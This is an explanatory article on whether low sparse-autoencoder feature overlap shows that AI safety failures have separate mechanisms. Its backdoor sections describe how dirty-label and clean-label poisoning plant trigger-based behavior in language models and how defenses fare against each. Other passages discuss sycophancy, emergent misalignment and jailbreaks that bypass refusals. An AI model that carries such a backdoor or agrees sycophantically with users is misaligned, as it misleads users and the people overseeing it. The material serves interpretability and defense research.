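# Sparse autoencoder feature overlap as evidence that two AI safety failures are independent

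## Sparse autoencoders, feature sets and what "independent" can mean

Feature overlap measures how much two behaviors of a language model have in common internally. Researchers compute it with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few "features", many of which correspond to concepts a person can recognize. In AI safety the behaviors are usually failures: the model complies with a harmful request, agrees with a user who is plainly wrong (sycophancy), or responds to a trigger with behavior that an attacker planted during training (a backdoor). When two failures share few features, some researchers conclude that they have separate mechanisms and that a defense against one will not help against the other.

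A developer who accepts that two failures are independent may build two defenses where one would have been enough, or may rely on one defense to work when the other fails. Whether feature overlap supports that conclusion depends partly on which features count as belonging to each failure and what "independent" means, both of which are decided before any comparison.

### Activations, directions and features

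A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called an activation. SAE studies mostly use the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A direction is a vector in the same space. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, which can change what the model writes.

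*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, is based on two hypotheses. The first is that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. The second, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions. If both are right, a single number in the activation means little by itself, so a researcher has to look for the directions.

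An SAE is a way of looking for them. In the notation of Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, it takes an activation r with d numbers and computes

z = σ(W_enc(r − b))

r̂ = W_dec z + b

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices and b is a learned offset. The function σ sets negative and small values to zero, so most of the m entries of z are zero. The dictionary size m is much larger than d. Each entry z_i is the activation of feature i and is never negative. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction r̂ when it is active. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activation of the features, which keeps the number of active features small. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average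 fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activation perfectly with no active feature in common. Suppose r = (4, 5) and b = (1, 1), and the first SAE has three decoder vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which its encoder also uses. Subtracting the offset leaves (3, 4), whose products with the three vectors are 3, 4 and 5. If σ sets everything below 4.5 to zero, then z = (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction is 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + (1, 1) = (4, 5). A second SAE that had learned only (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a threshold below 3, would reconstruct the same activation from those two features at strengths 3 and 4.

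### How a failure becomes a set of features

To link features to a failure, a researcher needs to compare cases with the failure to cases without it. Both can come from the same model. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, sampled a model repeatedly on the same prompts and paired completions that showed the failure with completions that did not. The comparison can also be between two models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, which had made the model misbehave far outside the subject of the advice. Comparing models this way also picks up features that shift only because the model has seen a lot of text on one subject, such as medicine. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore uses a second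 model, fine-tuned on harmless data from the same domain, as its reference so that these shifts cancel out.

Zeng and colleagues combined the two designs to study backdoors, testing a clean and a poisoned model, each with and without the trigger. They measured the margin, which is the model's output score for the attacker's target minus its score for the correct label. In three attacks, adding the trigger to the clean model's input raised the margin by at most 0.7, and poisoning the weights without adding the trigger raised it by at most 2.9. Doing both raised it by 15 to 27. Testing either change alone, starting from the clean model without the trigger, would have revealed very little of the backdoor.

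Averaging over many inputs is essential because small changes in wording can change which features are active. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same word in "yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the noun's features.

After choosing the contrast, the researcher scores every feature and keeps the k features with the highest scores, called the top-k set. Three kinds of score are common.

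The simplest criterion is the change in average activation between the two sides of the contrast. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased, kept the top 1,000, steered the model with each, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. But a failure may consist of features becoming less active, which a ranking by increase would miss. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selected features by contrasting harmful requests with jailbroken versions, which were reworked to get past the model's refusals. All of the top 25 features were less active under the jailbreak, and only six fired on any of the jailbroken training samples, so a ranking by increase would have found none of them. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) raises the same objection to methods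 that select from the features active on a prompt.

Another way to score features starts from the raw activations. The average activation with the failure minus the average without it gives a direction called the difference in means. Each feature's score is the cosine between its decoder vector and this direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) used this score to keep the top 200 of 131,072 features. The ten features it presents for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, scored only between 0.079 and 0.134, so none of them closely matches the direction.

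*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that running the difference vector through the SAE's encoder and reading off the active features gives misleading results, for two reasons. First, the encoder is trained on ordinary activations, and a difference vector is so much shorter that the encoder's built-in offsets outweigh it. The strongest feature for the paper's vector had an activation of 95.04, and the same feature had an activation of 89.06 for a vector of zeros. Second, a difference can be negative but a feature activation cannot, so the encoder turns negative differences into zeros. Of the features active on either side of the paper's contrast, 51.2% were stronger on the negative side.

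Attribution, the remaining score, estimates how much a feature contributed to the output. The direct way would be to remove each feature's direction in turn and measure how much less probable the bad completion becomes. With about two million features that is too expensive, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing used a first-order approximation:

δ_i = −(g · d_i) × ((a − ā) · d_i)

Here d_i is the decoder vector, a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the completion (the loss is low when the completion is probable). One factor is how strongly the output responds to the direction d_i, and the other is how far the activation has moved along it from the average. They then took the difference in δ between bad and good completions and kept the top 100 features.

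The scores disagree because attribution multiplies a feature's change in activation by its effect on the output per unit. Suppose feature A rises by 8 units in the failure, and each unit adds 0.05 to the log-probability of the bad output, while feature B rises by 1.5 units worth 0.9 each. A ranks higher by change in activation (8 against 1.5), but B ranks higher by attribution (1.35 against 0.4). The cosine score can pick out a feature that ranks high on neither measure. In the case that Mayne and colleagues studied, feature 3517 was rarely active on either side of the contrast. But its decoder vector pointed nearly opposite to the decoder vector of a feature active on the negative side (their cosine was −0.82), so the difference vector aligned with feature 3517's. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a related divide in Google's Gemma 2 models, where features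 that track patterns in the input rarely have a clear effect on the output. The input-tracking features dominate the early layers.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of the 16,384 features in one SAE for a single behavior, answering "True" or "False" to factual statements under an instruction to deceive. One ranked features by their alignment with the direction of a probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations. The other ranked them by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. The two top-100 sets shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. Ablating (removing) 16 features chosen by both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features chosen only by the probe ranking and 1% for random features.

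Scoring methods do not always disagree this much. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), three attribution methods agreed moderately to strongly with one another, although probe weights were largely uncorrelated with them. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that two selection methods chose largely the same features. It is safer to score both failures the same way, because otherwise a low overlap may reflect only the change of score.

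Even with a fixed score, the top-k set is one reasonable choice among several. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tried four statistical scores for choosing which features to steer with. They kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of these sets steered better than the top 100. They attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features, some ranked high and others far down the list.

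### Measures of overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the number of features that appear in both sets. Jaccard overlap divides this count by the number of features that appear in either set, so two sets of size k that share s features have a Jaccard overlap of s / (2k − s). Tiwari and colleagues report 12 shared features, which is 12% of each set but a Jaccard overlap of only 12/188, or 0.06, so a reader has to check which figure a paper reports. Neither figure means much without the overlap expected by chance, which depends on k and on the dictionary size.

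Both measures count every feature equally. Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied two failures, broad misalignment and undue validation of a user's beliefs, and found that the same feature, which they called "provocative", ranked first for both. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested for either failure. Two sets of 100 features that shared only such a feature would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.005.

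Both measures also treat two features as either identical or different, so near-duplicates count as different. They cannot compare features from separate SAEs, because each SAE's feature numbering is arbitrary. Cosines address both problems, but papers use the word "cosine" for three different comparisons.

The cosine similarity between two features' decoder vectors compares what the features add to the activation. The ten features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* have decoder vectors that are much more alike than those of random features, though not equivalent. Two sets that share no features, but each contain one of these ten, are therefore more similar than their Jaccard overlap of zero suggests. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) lists what this cosine does not test, including whether the two features are active on the same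 tokens and whether one changes the other.

One can compare two failures without an SAE by reducing each to a single vector, such as its difference in means, and taking the cosine between the vectors. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, where the model echoes a user's false claim, with genuine agreement, where the claim is true. The cosine was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose again from layer 30. A comparison at a single layer could therefore have shown almost any degree of overlap.

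A cosine between activation profiles compares when two features are active. If h_j and h_k are their activations across many inputs, it is

mean(h_j h_k) / √(mean(h_j²) × mean(h_k²))

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that this quantity and the cosine between decoder vectors do not constrain each other. Two features can have the same decoder vector and never be active together, or perpendicular decoder vectors and always be active in proportion. Neither cosine settles whether removing one feature changes the output in the same way as removing the other. When the output depends linearly on the activation through a matrix J, the similarity of those two changes is

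(cosine of the activation profiles) × (cosine between J d_j and J d_k)

J can send two perpendicular decoder vectors to the same output. The two features then push the output the same way, even though their decoder cosine is 0. A real model is not linear, so the formula is an approximation for small ablations, but this possibility is the clearest mathematical reason to distrust inferring different effects directly from different features.

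### Four senses of "independent"

Two failures are independent in the weakest sense if their feature sets have little in common. This claim is about a dictionary and a scoring rule, and measuring the overlap tests it directly.

Two failures are independent in a causal sense if intervening on one leaves the other unchanged. Vennemeyer and colleagues write that "geometric separability alone does not imply functional independence", so they also tested steering. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement and flattery nearly unchanged. Steering the other two behaviors was similarly selective. *TrustMI* (2026) presents a method for controlling how far a model trusts its user. Its directions had average cosines below 0.02 in absolute value with those for refusal and sycophancy. The study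 still compared the effects of steering, because nearly perpendicular directions can act alike, and found that the effects differed. A stricter causal notion, representational independence, also requires that ablating either direction leave the other's expression unchanged at every layer.

Two failures A and B are statistically independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). This matters most to someone who stacks defenses. If two defenses each fail on 10% of inputs, both fail on 1% of inputs when the failures are independent, but on 10% when they fail on the same inputs. The definition doesn't involve features, and two failures with separate mechanisms can still be statistically dependent if the same sort of input, such as a long adversarial one, tends to trigger both.

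In the practical sense, two failures are independent if a defense built for one does not reduce the other. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), for example, training that reduced sycophancy in three Qwen3.5 models did not consistently make them refuse more harmful requests, and random directions could match or exceed the gains in refusal.

A claim that a defense transfers can be about a fitted defense or a defense recipe. A fitted defense has its features or weights already fixed, such as "hold these 50 features at zero". A recipe is the procedure that produced it, which can be rerun on a new failure. The backdoor experiments of Zeng and colleagues concern recipes. They studied dirty-label attacks, which give the poisoned training samples false labels, and clean-label attacks, which keep the labels correct. Each attack had its own poisoned model, so every defense had to be fitted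 again for each one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing recipe called BEEAR cut the average attack success rate to 17.3% for dirty-label attacks but left it around 90% for clean-label ones. With another recipe, RepGuard, the averages were 91.7% for dirty-label attacks and 30.6% for clean-label ones. Their own recipe finds the features whose activations differ most from those on a clean sample and clamps them to the values they take in a reference model. With the original pretrained model as the reference, average success fell to at most 8.1% for dirty-label attacks and 9.6% for clean-label ones. These results don't show whether clamping the features found for one backdoor would stop the other.

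### The inference as a chain

The argument from overlap to defenses has two links:

1. The top-k sets of two failures share few features, so the failures have separate mechanisms.
2. The failures have separate mechanisms, so a defense against one will not reduce the other.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) takes a step like the first, but with attention heads (components that move information between tokens) instead of SAE features. It reports an average cosine of −0.22 between a direction for sycophancy and one for truthfulness, and a 32% overlap between the top 32 heads for each. It treats the two behaviors as having largely separate mechanisms, a reading it also supports with steering. However, a cosine of −0.22 means that pushing the activation along one direction also moves it somewhat backwards along the other.

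The first link assumes that a common mechanism would put the same features in both sets. This holds only if each set captures what its failure uses and the SAE represents a mechanism with the same features wherever that mechanism operates. The shared part of the mechanism must also lie in the layer under study and in the part of the activation that the SAE reconstructs.

The second link assumes that a defense acts only through the mechanism it was built for. Zeng and colleagues use this link to explain why existing defenses fail across attack types. Among the highest-scoring features, 47.0% for dirty-label attacks were active only when trigger and poisoned weights occurred together, while 45.9% for clean-label attacks also took part in normal operation. Zeng and colleagues call the resulting gap in defenses structural. But these are proportions of feature types, which do not measure how many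 individual features the attacks share, and the clamping recipe worked on both kinds of attack despite the different proportions. The assumption is weaker still for a defense that does not touch the mechanism, such as a filter that blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the model, because it can stop two failures that have nothing in common inside the model.

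## The view that low overlap shows separate mechanisms

The simplest explanation for a low overlap is that the model produces the two failures in different ways. Supporters of this view can accept that a crude comparison proves little. A good comparison would use features fine enough to separate concepts that a single direction combines, and would score each feature by its effect on the output. If the two failures still share almost no features, there is little reason to expect a defense that acts on the features of one to reduce the other.

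Directions do combine distinct features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) breaks a model's refusal direction into SAE features and finds seven that govern tone, including a hedge, a polite phrasing and an apology. Only one of the seven, feature 2191, produces the opening word that carries the causal effect. Two failures could therefore have nearly the same direction and still differ in the causally important feature.

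Steering with features can also be more precise than steering with directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, which covers four models and thirteen jailbreaks, steering selected features balanced safety against usefulness at least as well as defenses built on the raw activations. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on a backdoor that makes a model misjudge sentiment. Suppressing one feature cut the attack's success by 96%, while a difference-in-means direction taken from another backdoor had no effect. The comparison somewhat favors the feature, because that feature was the best of five that recurred across three backdoors, while the direction came from only one.

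There is also some support for the inference that separate mechanisms need separate defenses. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered different forms of sycophancy separately, and the training in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* reduced sycophancy without consistently strengthening refusal. But neither study compares the feature sets of two failures. Zeng and colleagues' backdoor study, published in August 2026, is the most developed attempt to use features to explain why defenses fail.

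### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds poisoned samples to the training data so that the model learns to give a target label whenever the input contains a trigger. In a dirty-label attack on a model that classifies film reviews, the attacker adds negative reviews that contain the trigger and are falsely labelled "positive". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds positive reviews that contain the trigger and keep their true label. In both cases, the attacker wants the trained model to label a negative review "positive" when it contains the trigger and to behave normally otherwise.

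*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that anyone who inspects a dirty-label sample closely can see that its label is wrong. Clean-label samples pass that inspection, but they are harder to make because the trigger has to fit the text without distorting its meaning.

The two attacks could plausibly work differently inside the model. In dirty-label training, the text points to one label and the trigger to another, so the model has to learn that the trigger overrides the text. In clean-label training, both point to the same label, and the model may simply attach the trigger to features it already uses to recognize the target class.

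Zeng and colleagues planted both kinds of backdoor in three open models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). They used three datasets (news topics, film-review sentiment and safety-related instructions) and three triggers (a rare word, a phrase and a writing style), for 54 settings in all.

### Four defenses, two kinds of attack

They then tested four existing recipes. In *BEEAR*, a different group also led by a Zeng (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) observed that quite different triggers shift a model's activations in a fairly uniform way. Their recipe alternates between finding a single vector that brings out the unwanted behavior on many prompts when added to the activations, and training the model to behave safely while that vector is present.

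*CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) targets another symptom of a backdoor, the abrupt change in activations from one layer to the next when a trigger is present. The method fine-tunes the model on 100 clean samples, with small perturbations added to the input, to keep activations similar between consecutive layers. The third method, RepGuard, separates abnormal features from those that carry the meaning of the text. The last, DeCE, replaces the usual training loss.

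These are the average attack success rates on Llama, over the three datasets and three triggers:

| Defense | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 94.8% |
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

BEEAR and CROW work well on dirty-label attacks but barely work on clean-label ones. RepGuard does the reverse, and DeCE partly helps with both. The pattern is the same on the other two models. For example, RepGuard left the success rate of dirty-label attacks at 84.8% on Qwen and 87.4% on Gemma, but cut that of clean-label attacks to 22.4% and 26.8%.

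A reversal this large and regular is unlikely to be noise, but the individual figures should be treated with caution. Zeng and colleagues list identical undefended success rates for all three models, which is implausible for models poisoned separately. For Llama, the listed rates also differ from the undefended rates given alongside the clamping results. The success rate of the rare-word, dirty-label attack on safety instructions is 82.4% in one place and 61.2% in the other.

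Two of the recipes did much better in their developers' own tests. *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024) reports that DeCE reduced attack success to 0% on code models, and the *RepGuard* paper reports an average reduction of nearly 80% over four types of attack. Misuse is unlikely to explain the difference for RepGuard, since Chenxu Niu worked on both papers. But a recipe can fail on an attack because it needs different settings, even if its basic assumption holds. Min and colleagues found that CROW left one backdoor at 19.63% success, and that raising one weight in the training objective by 1 brought it below 3%.

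### From a backdoor to four feature roles

To explain the reversal, Zeng and colleagues used their comparison of clean and poisoned models with and without the trigger. Write g_pt for the margin between the target label and the correct one in the poisoned model with the trigger, g_pc for the poisoned model on the clean input, and g_ct and g_cc for the same two inputs to the clean model. The part of the shift that neither change produces alone is

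interaction = (g_pt − g_pc) − (g_ct − g_cc)

In the dirty-label attack with a phrase as its trigger, the margin rose by 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this, the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, and their interaction for 18.2. The interaction made up at least 86.6% of the shift in each of the three dirty-label attacks in this comparison. Any successful backdoor should show a similarly large interaction, because it is designed to have little effect unless the trigger and the poisoned weights are both present. So the decomposition doesn't distinguish one kind of backdoor from another. To do that, Zeng and colleagues examined the features behind the shift.

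They scored each feature by its direct contribution to the margin:

contribution of feature i = z_i × (d_i · (u_target − u_source))

Here z_i is the feature's activation, d_i is its decoder vector, and u_target and u_source are the vectors the model's output layer uses to score the target label and the original label. The product in brackets is how much one unit of activation favors the target label. Zeng and colleagues averaged the change in this contribution between the clean model without the trigger and the poisoned model with it, and kept the 60 features with the largest changes, positive or negative. The formula ignores how later layers use a feature, so a feature that works by altering later computations can be essential to the backdoor and still score close to zero.

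Each selected feature then received one of four roles, according to its average activation in the four conditions. The study gives one example of each:

| Feature | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | Interaction |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | Suppressed |
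| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | Mixed |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | Weight-modified |

An interaction feature is more than twice as active when the trigger and poisoned weights are both present as in any other condition, after a small floor is added to the other conditions' values. A suppressed feature is normally active but nearly inactive when the backdoor fires. Feature 22694 normally favors the correct label, so its suppression raised the margin by 5.47, more than the 4.34 from feature 117312. A weight-modified feature is more than twice as active in the poisoned model as in the clean one, with or without the trigger. All other features are classified as mixed.

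On news topics with Gemma, 27 to 35 of the top 60 features were interaction features in the dirty-label attacks, compared with 10 to 16 in the clean-label attacks. Mixed features numbered 9 to 13 in the dirty-label attacks and 23 to 26 in the clean-label attacks. Across the whole study, interaction was the most common role in all 27 dirty-label settings, and mixed was the most common in all 27 clean-label settings.

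This is roughly what one would expect from the difference in training, and Zeng and colleagues use it to explain why different defenses suit different backdoors. On their account, BEEAR and CROW suit a backdoor that is separate from normal processing, as dirty-label backdoors mostly are. RepGuard and DeCE reshape the model's representations, so they suit a backdoor entangled with normal features, but they do not directly target the sharply activated features of a dirty-label attack.

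The direction of the contrast is more secure than its size. Dirty-label attacks had a larger share of interaction features than clean-label attacks in every variation that Zeng and colleagues tried, including different thresholds, numbers of features and SAEs. But the gap varied widely. With one alternative SAE for Gemma, the shares were 35.6% for dirty-label and 29.8% for clean-label attacks, while with one for Llama they were 85.9% and 4.3%. A feature's role also depends on the chosen threshold. Feature 70759 would move from mixed to interaction if an interaction feature had to be only 1.5 times as active instead of twice.

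The results of one of these checks are inconsistent with the published rule. Under that rule, raising the floor makes it harder for a feature to qualify as an interaction feature, so the share of interaction features can only fall or stay the same. But for dirty-label attacks on Llama, with the usual factor of two, the share rises from 37.6% at the lowest floor to 95.9% at the highest. Either the rule or the results must differ from what the paper describes.

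### Do the roles explain the defenses?

Even if the proportions are right, they don't show how many features two attacks share. A role describes how a feature behaves under one attack, and the same feature can have a different role under another. Suppose a feature has an average activation of 3 in the three conditions where the backdoor is inactive. If one attack raises it to 14 and another raises it to 6, it counts as an interaction feature for the first attack and a mixed feature for the second. Two attacks could therefore use the same 60 features with very different proportions of roles, or have identical proportions and no features in common.

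Backdoors that look unrelated can share features. Zeng and colleagues describe their study as the first attempt to apply SAEs to backdoors in language models, but Mahmoud and colleagues had published such a study two months earlier, with nearly the opposite message. Mahmoud and colleagues listed the ten features that shifted most under each of three backdoors and found that five features appeared on at least two of the lists. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, likewise found that training a model to unlearn one backdoor can suppress others. Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare dirty-label with clean-label poisoning, so the two SAE studies can both be right. Still, anyone claiming that different backdoors generally need different defenses would have to account for these results.

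Zeng and colleagues first measured which defenses failed, then looked for a difference between the attacks that could explain the failures. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but the failures it was formed to explain cannot also count as successful predictions. The hypothesis also fits only three of the four defenses. DeCE, like RepGuard, is supposed to suit clean-label attacks, yet it did slightly worse on them than on dirty-label attacks in all three models (63.3% against 59.9% on Llama, 60.6% against 56.4% on Gemma, and 57.5% against 51.8% on Qwen).

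The explanation could also have been consistent with the opposite result from RepGuard. RepGuard did worst in the dirty-label case, where the backdoor's features are already separate. One might have expected it to work best there, because it identifies suspicious features and isolates them from useful ones.

A more demanding test is whether the roles predict results within one kind of attack. If BEEAR works because dirty-label backdoors rely on interaction features, it should work better where there are more of these features. In the nine dirty-label settings on Llama, the correlation between the number of interaction features and the backdoor's remaining success rate after BEEAR is only −0.15. The sentiment backdoor with a phrase trigger had the fewest interaction features, 25, and the second-lowest remaining success rate, 13.2%. Nine settings with counts between 25 and 33 are too little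 data to refute the explanation, but they don't support it.

### One recipe for both kinds of attack

Zeng and colleagues' own clamping recipe worked against both kinds of attack, which is the main reason not to call the gap in defenses structural. The recipe measures how far each feature shifts from its average on clean inputs, divides that by the feature's usual variation, and selects the features with the largest results. It replaces only those features' values with values from the reference model. It also adds back the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that this error doesn't disturb the model. The recipe doesn't use the four roles or any knowledge of the trigger or target label.

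Zeng and colleagues report that, with a clean fine-tuned model as the reference, the average attack success rate on Llama is at most 6.1% for dirty-label attacks and 6.2% for clean-label ones. The individual results average 3.5% and 5.1%. With the original pretrained model as the reference, the individual results average 5.6% and 7.1%, and accuracy on clean inputs falls by up to 4.1 percentage points compared with an unpoisoned model. With either reference model, the method does far better across the two kinds of attack than any of the four earlier methods.

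There are good reasons to doubt that these numbers show how well the defense would work in practice. A defender who already has a clean model fine-tuned for the task could use it instead of the poisoned one. The pretrained reference is more realistic, but with it, clean-label attacks on Gemma's safety instructions still succeeded 24.9% of the time on average, compared with 8.2% for dirty-label attacks, so some of the earlier asymmetry remained. Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest success rate they could reach with little loss of accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure that rate, so they can't choose the settings that minimize it.

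The experiment is also weaker evidence about mechanism than it appears. Clamping replaces part of the poisoned model's activation with values from a model that has no backdoor. Replacing enough of it should make the attack fail whether or not the listed features were responsible. Clamping the same number of randomly chosen features would help test whether they were.

None of this shows that the two attacks need different defenses. One assumption, that backdoor features deviate from their normal values, was enough to build an effective defense against each attack, even though their features played different roles.

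Low overlap can support a narrower claim about fitted defenses. A clamp fitted to backdoor A changes only the features on A's list. If backdoor B works entirely through features that are not on that list, the clamp leaves them unchanged, and there is good reason to expect B to survive. Zeng and colleagues did not test this, because they selected a new list for each poisoned model.

The four earlier defenses were also recipes, so the problem was not that a fitted defense didn't transfer. A recipe can work against a new attack that uses different features from the last one, but only if the new attack has the property the recipe relies on, such as a uniform shift in activations for BEEAR or an abrupt change between layers for CROW. The roles of features are more direct evidence of that property than their overlap is. Low overlap is therefore a reason to refit a defense before relying on it against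 a second failure, but it does not show that the second failure needs a different kind of defense.

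## The view that feature sets reflect the dictionary more than the model

Two SAEs can reconstruct the same activations from different features, so a finding that two failures share no features may reflect the dictionary rather than the model. On this view, the features can still be meaningful, but their overlap can change with the choice of dictionary even though the model and the failures stay the same.

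*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how an SAE's features can depend on its size. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each color and each shape, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger SAE might have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". In the small dictionary, a blue square and a blue circle share "blue", one of the three features active on either, so their Jaccard overlap is 1/3. In the large dictionary their overlap is 0, although the model represents blue in the same way.

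### Feature splitting

The larger dictionary in this example combines features that are independent of each other. Feature splitting is similar, but starts from one general feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) explains it using punctuation. A small dictionary may have one feature for all punctuation marks, while a larger one has separate features for commas, periods and question marks and none for punctuation in general. Each narrow feature's decoder vector then includes the general direction, since every comma is also a punctuation mark.

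This happens because SAE training penalizes feature activations. Suppose the model's activation on a comma is g + c, where g and c are perpendicular unit vectors for punctuation and commas. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total of 2. A single feature with decoder vector (g + c)/√2 gives the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which cuts the penalty by 29%. But the SAE then needs a separate feature for every kind of punctuation mark, so a larger dictionary allows more splitting.

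*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It finds that training reliably recovers features when switching one off doesn't change the range of values the others can take. Punctuation and commas don't meet this condition, because something that isn't punctuation can't be a comma.

Splitting also occurs in real models. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B that track a token's first letter. One SAE had two features for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues' dictionary of 1 million features had a feature for popular tourist attractions that responded to both the Eiffel Tower and the Golden Gate Bridge. Their dictionary of 34 million had a feature that responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. They did not show that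 the first feature had split into the second, but the feature overlap between texts about the two landmarks could still depend on which dictionary a researcher used.

Splitting can also remove a shared concept from both top-k sets. Suppose a general feature is active on all of a failure's prompts, and a larger dictionary replaces it with eight features that are each active on an eighth of them. Each feature's average activation is then about an eighth as large, and all eight may rank too low to enter the top-k set. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a similar problem with testing features one at a time. When several features jointly represent a concept, each contains a scaled-down version of the concept's vector, so each scores lower than a single feature would.

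### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general feature remains in the dictionary but stops firing in some of the cases it should cover. Chanin and colleagues found that feature 6510 fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires on that token instead, and its decoder vector contains a little of the "starts with S" direction.

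The cosine between feature 1085 and the "starts with S" direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for feature 6510. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of that direction to the activation. Ablating feature 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other feature. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the "starts with S" component from feature 1085's decoder vector, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore still using the "starts with S" direction, even though feature 6510 did not fire.

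They reproduced the effect with artificial data built from four perpendicular directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then kept the same directions but changed the data so that direction 1 occurred only with direction 0. The SAE's feature for direction 0 stopped firing whenever direction 1 was present, and the decoder vector of its feature for direction 1 combined both directions.

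Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Bussmann and colleagues illustrate the effect of width with a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had features of their own.

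Absorption can make two failures look different just because their test prompts are about different subjects. Suppose an SAE has a general "harmful request" feature that does not fire on requests about weapons, because a "weapons" feature has absorbed those cases. If a researcher studies one failure with prompts about fraud and another with prompts about weapons, the general feature will appear only in the first failure's feature set. The model may still use the same "harmful request" direction in both.

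### Is there a right dictionary size?

This would matter less if one dictionary contained the model's real features, because researchers could use it for every comparison. Leask and colleagues call such a set of features canonical, meaning unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). Earlier researchers had conjectured that a large enough SAE might learn such a set. Leask and colleagues tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

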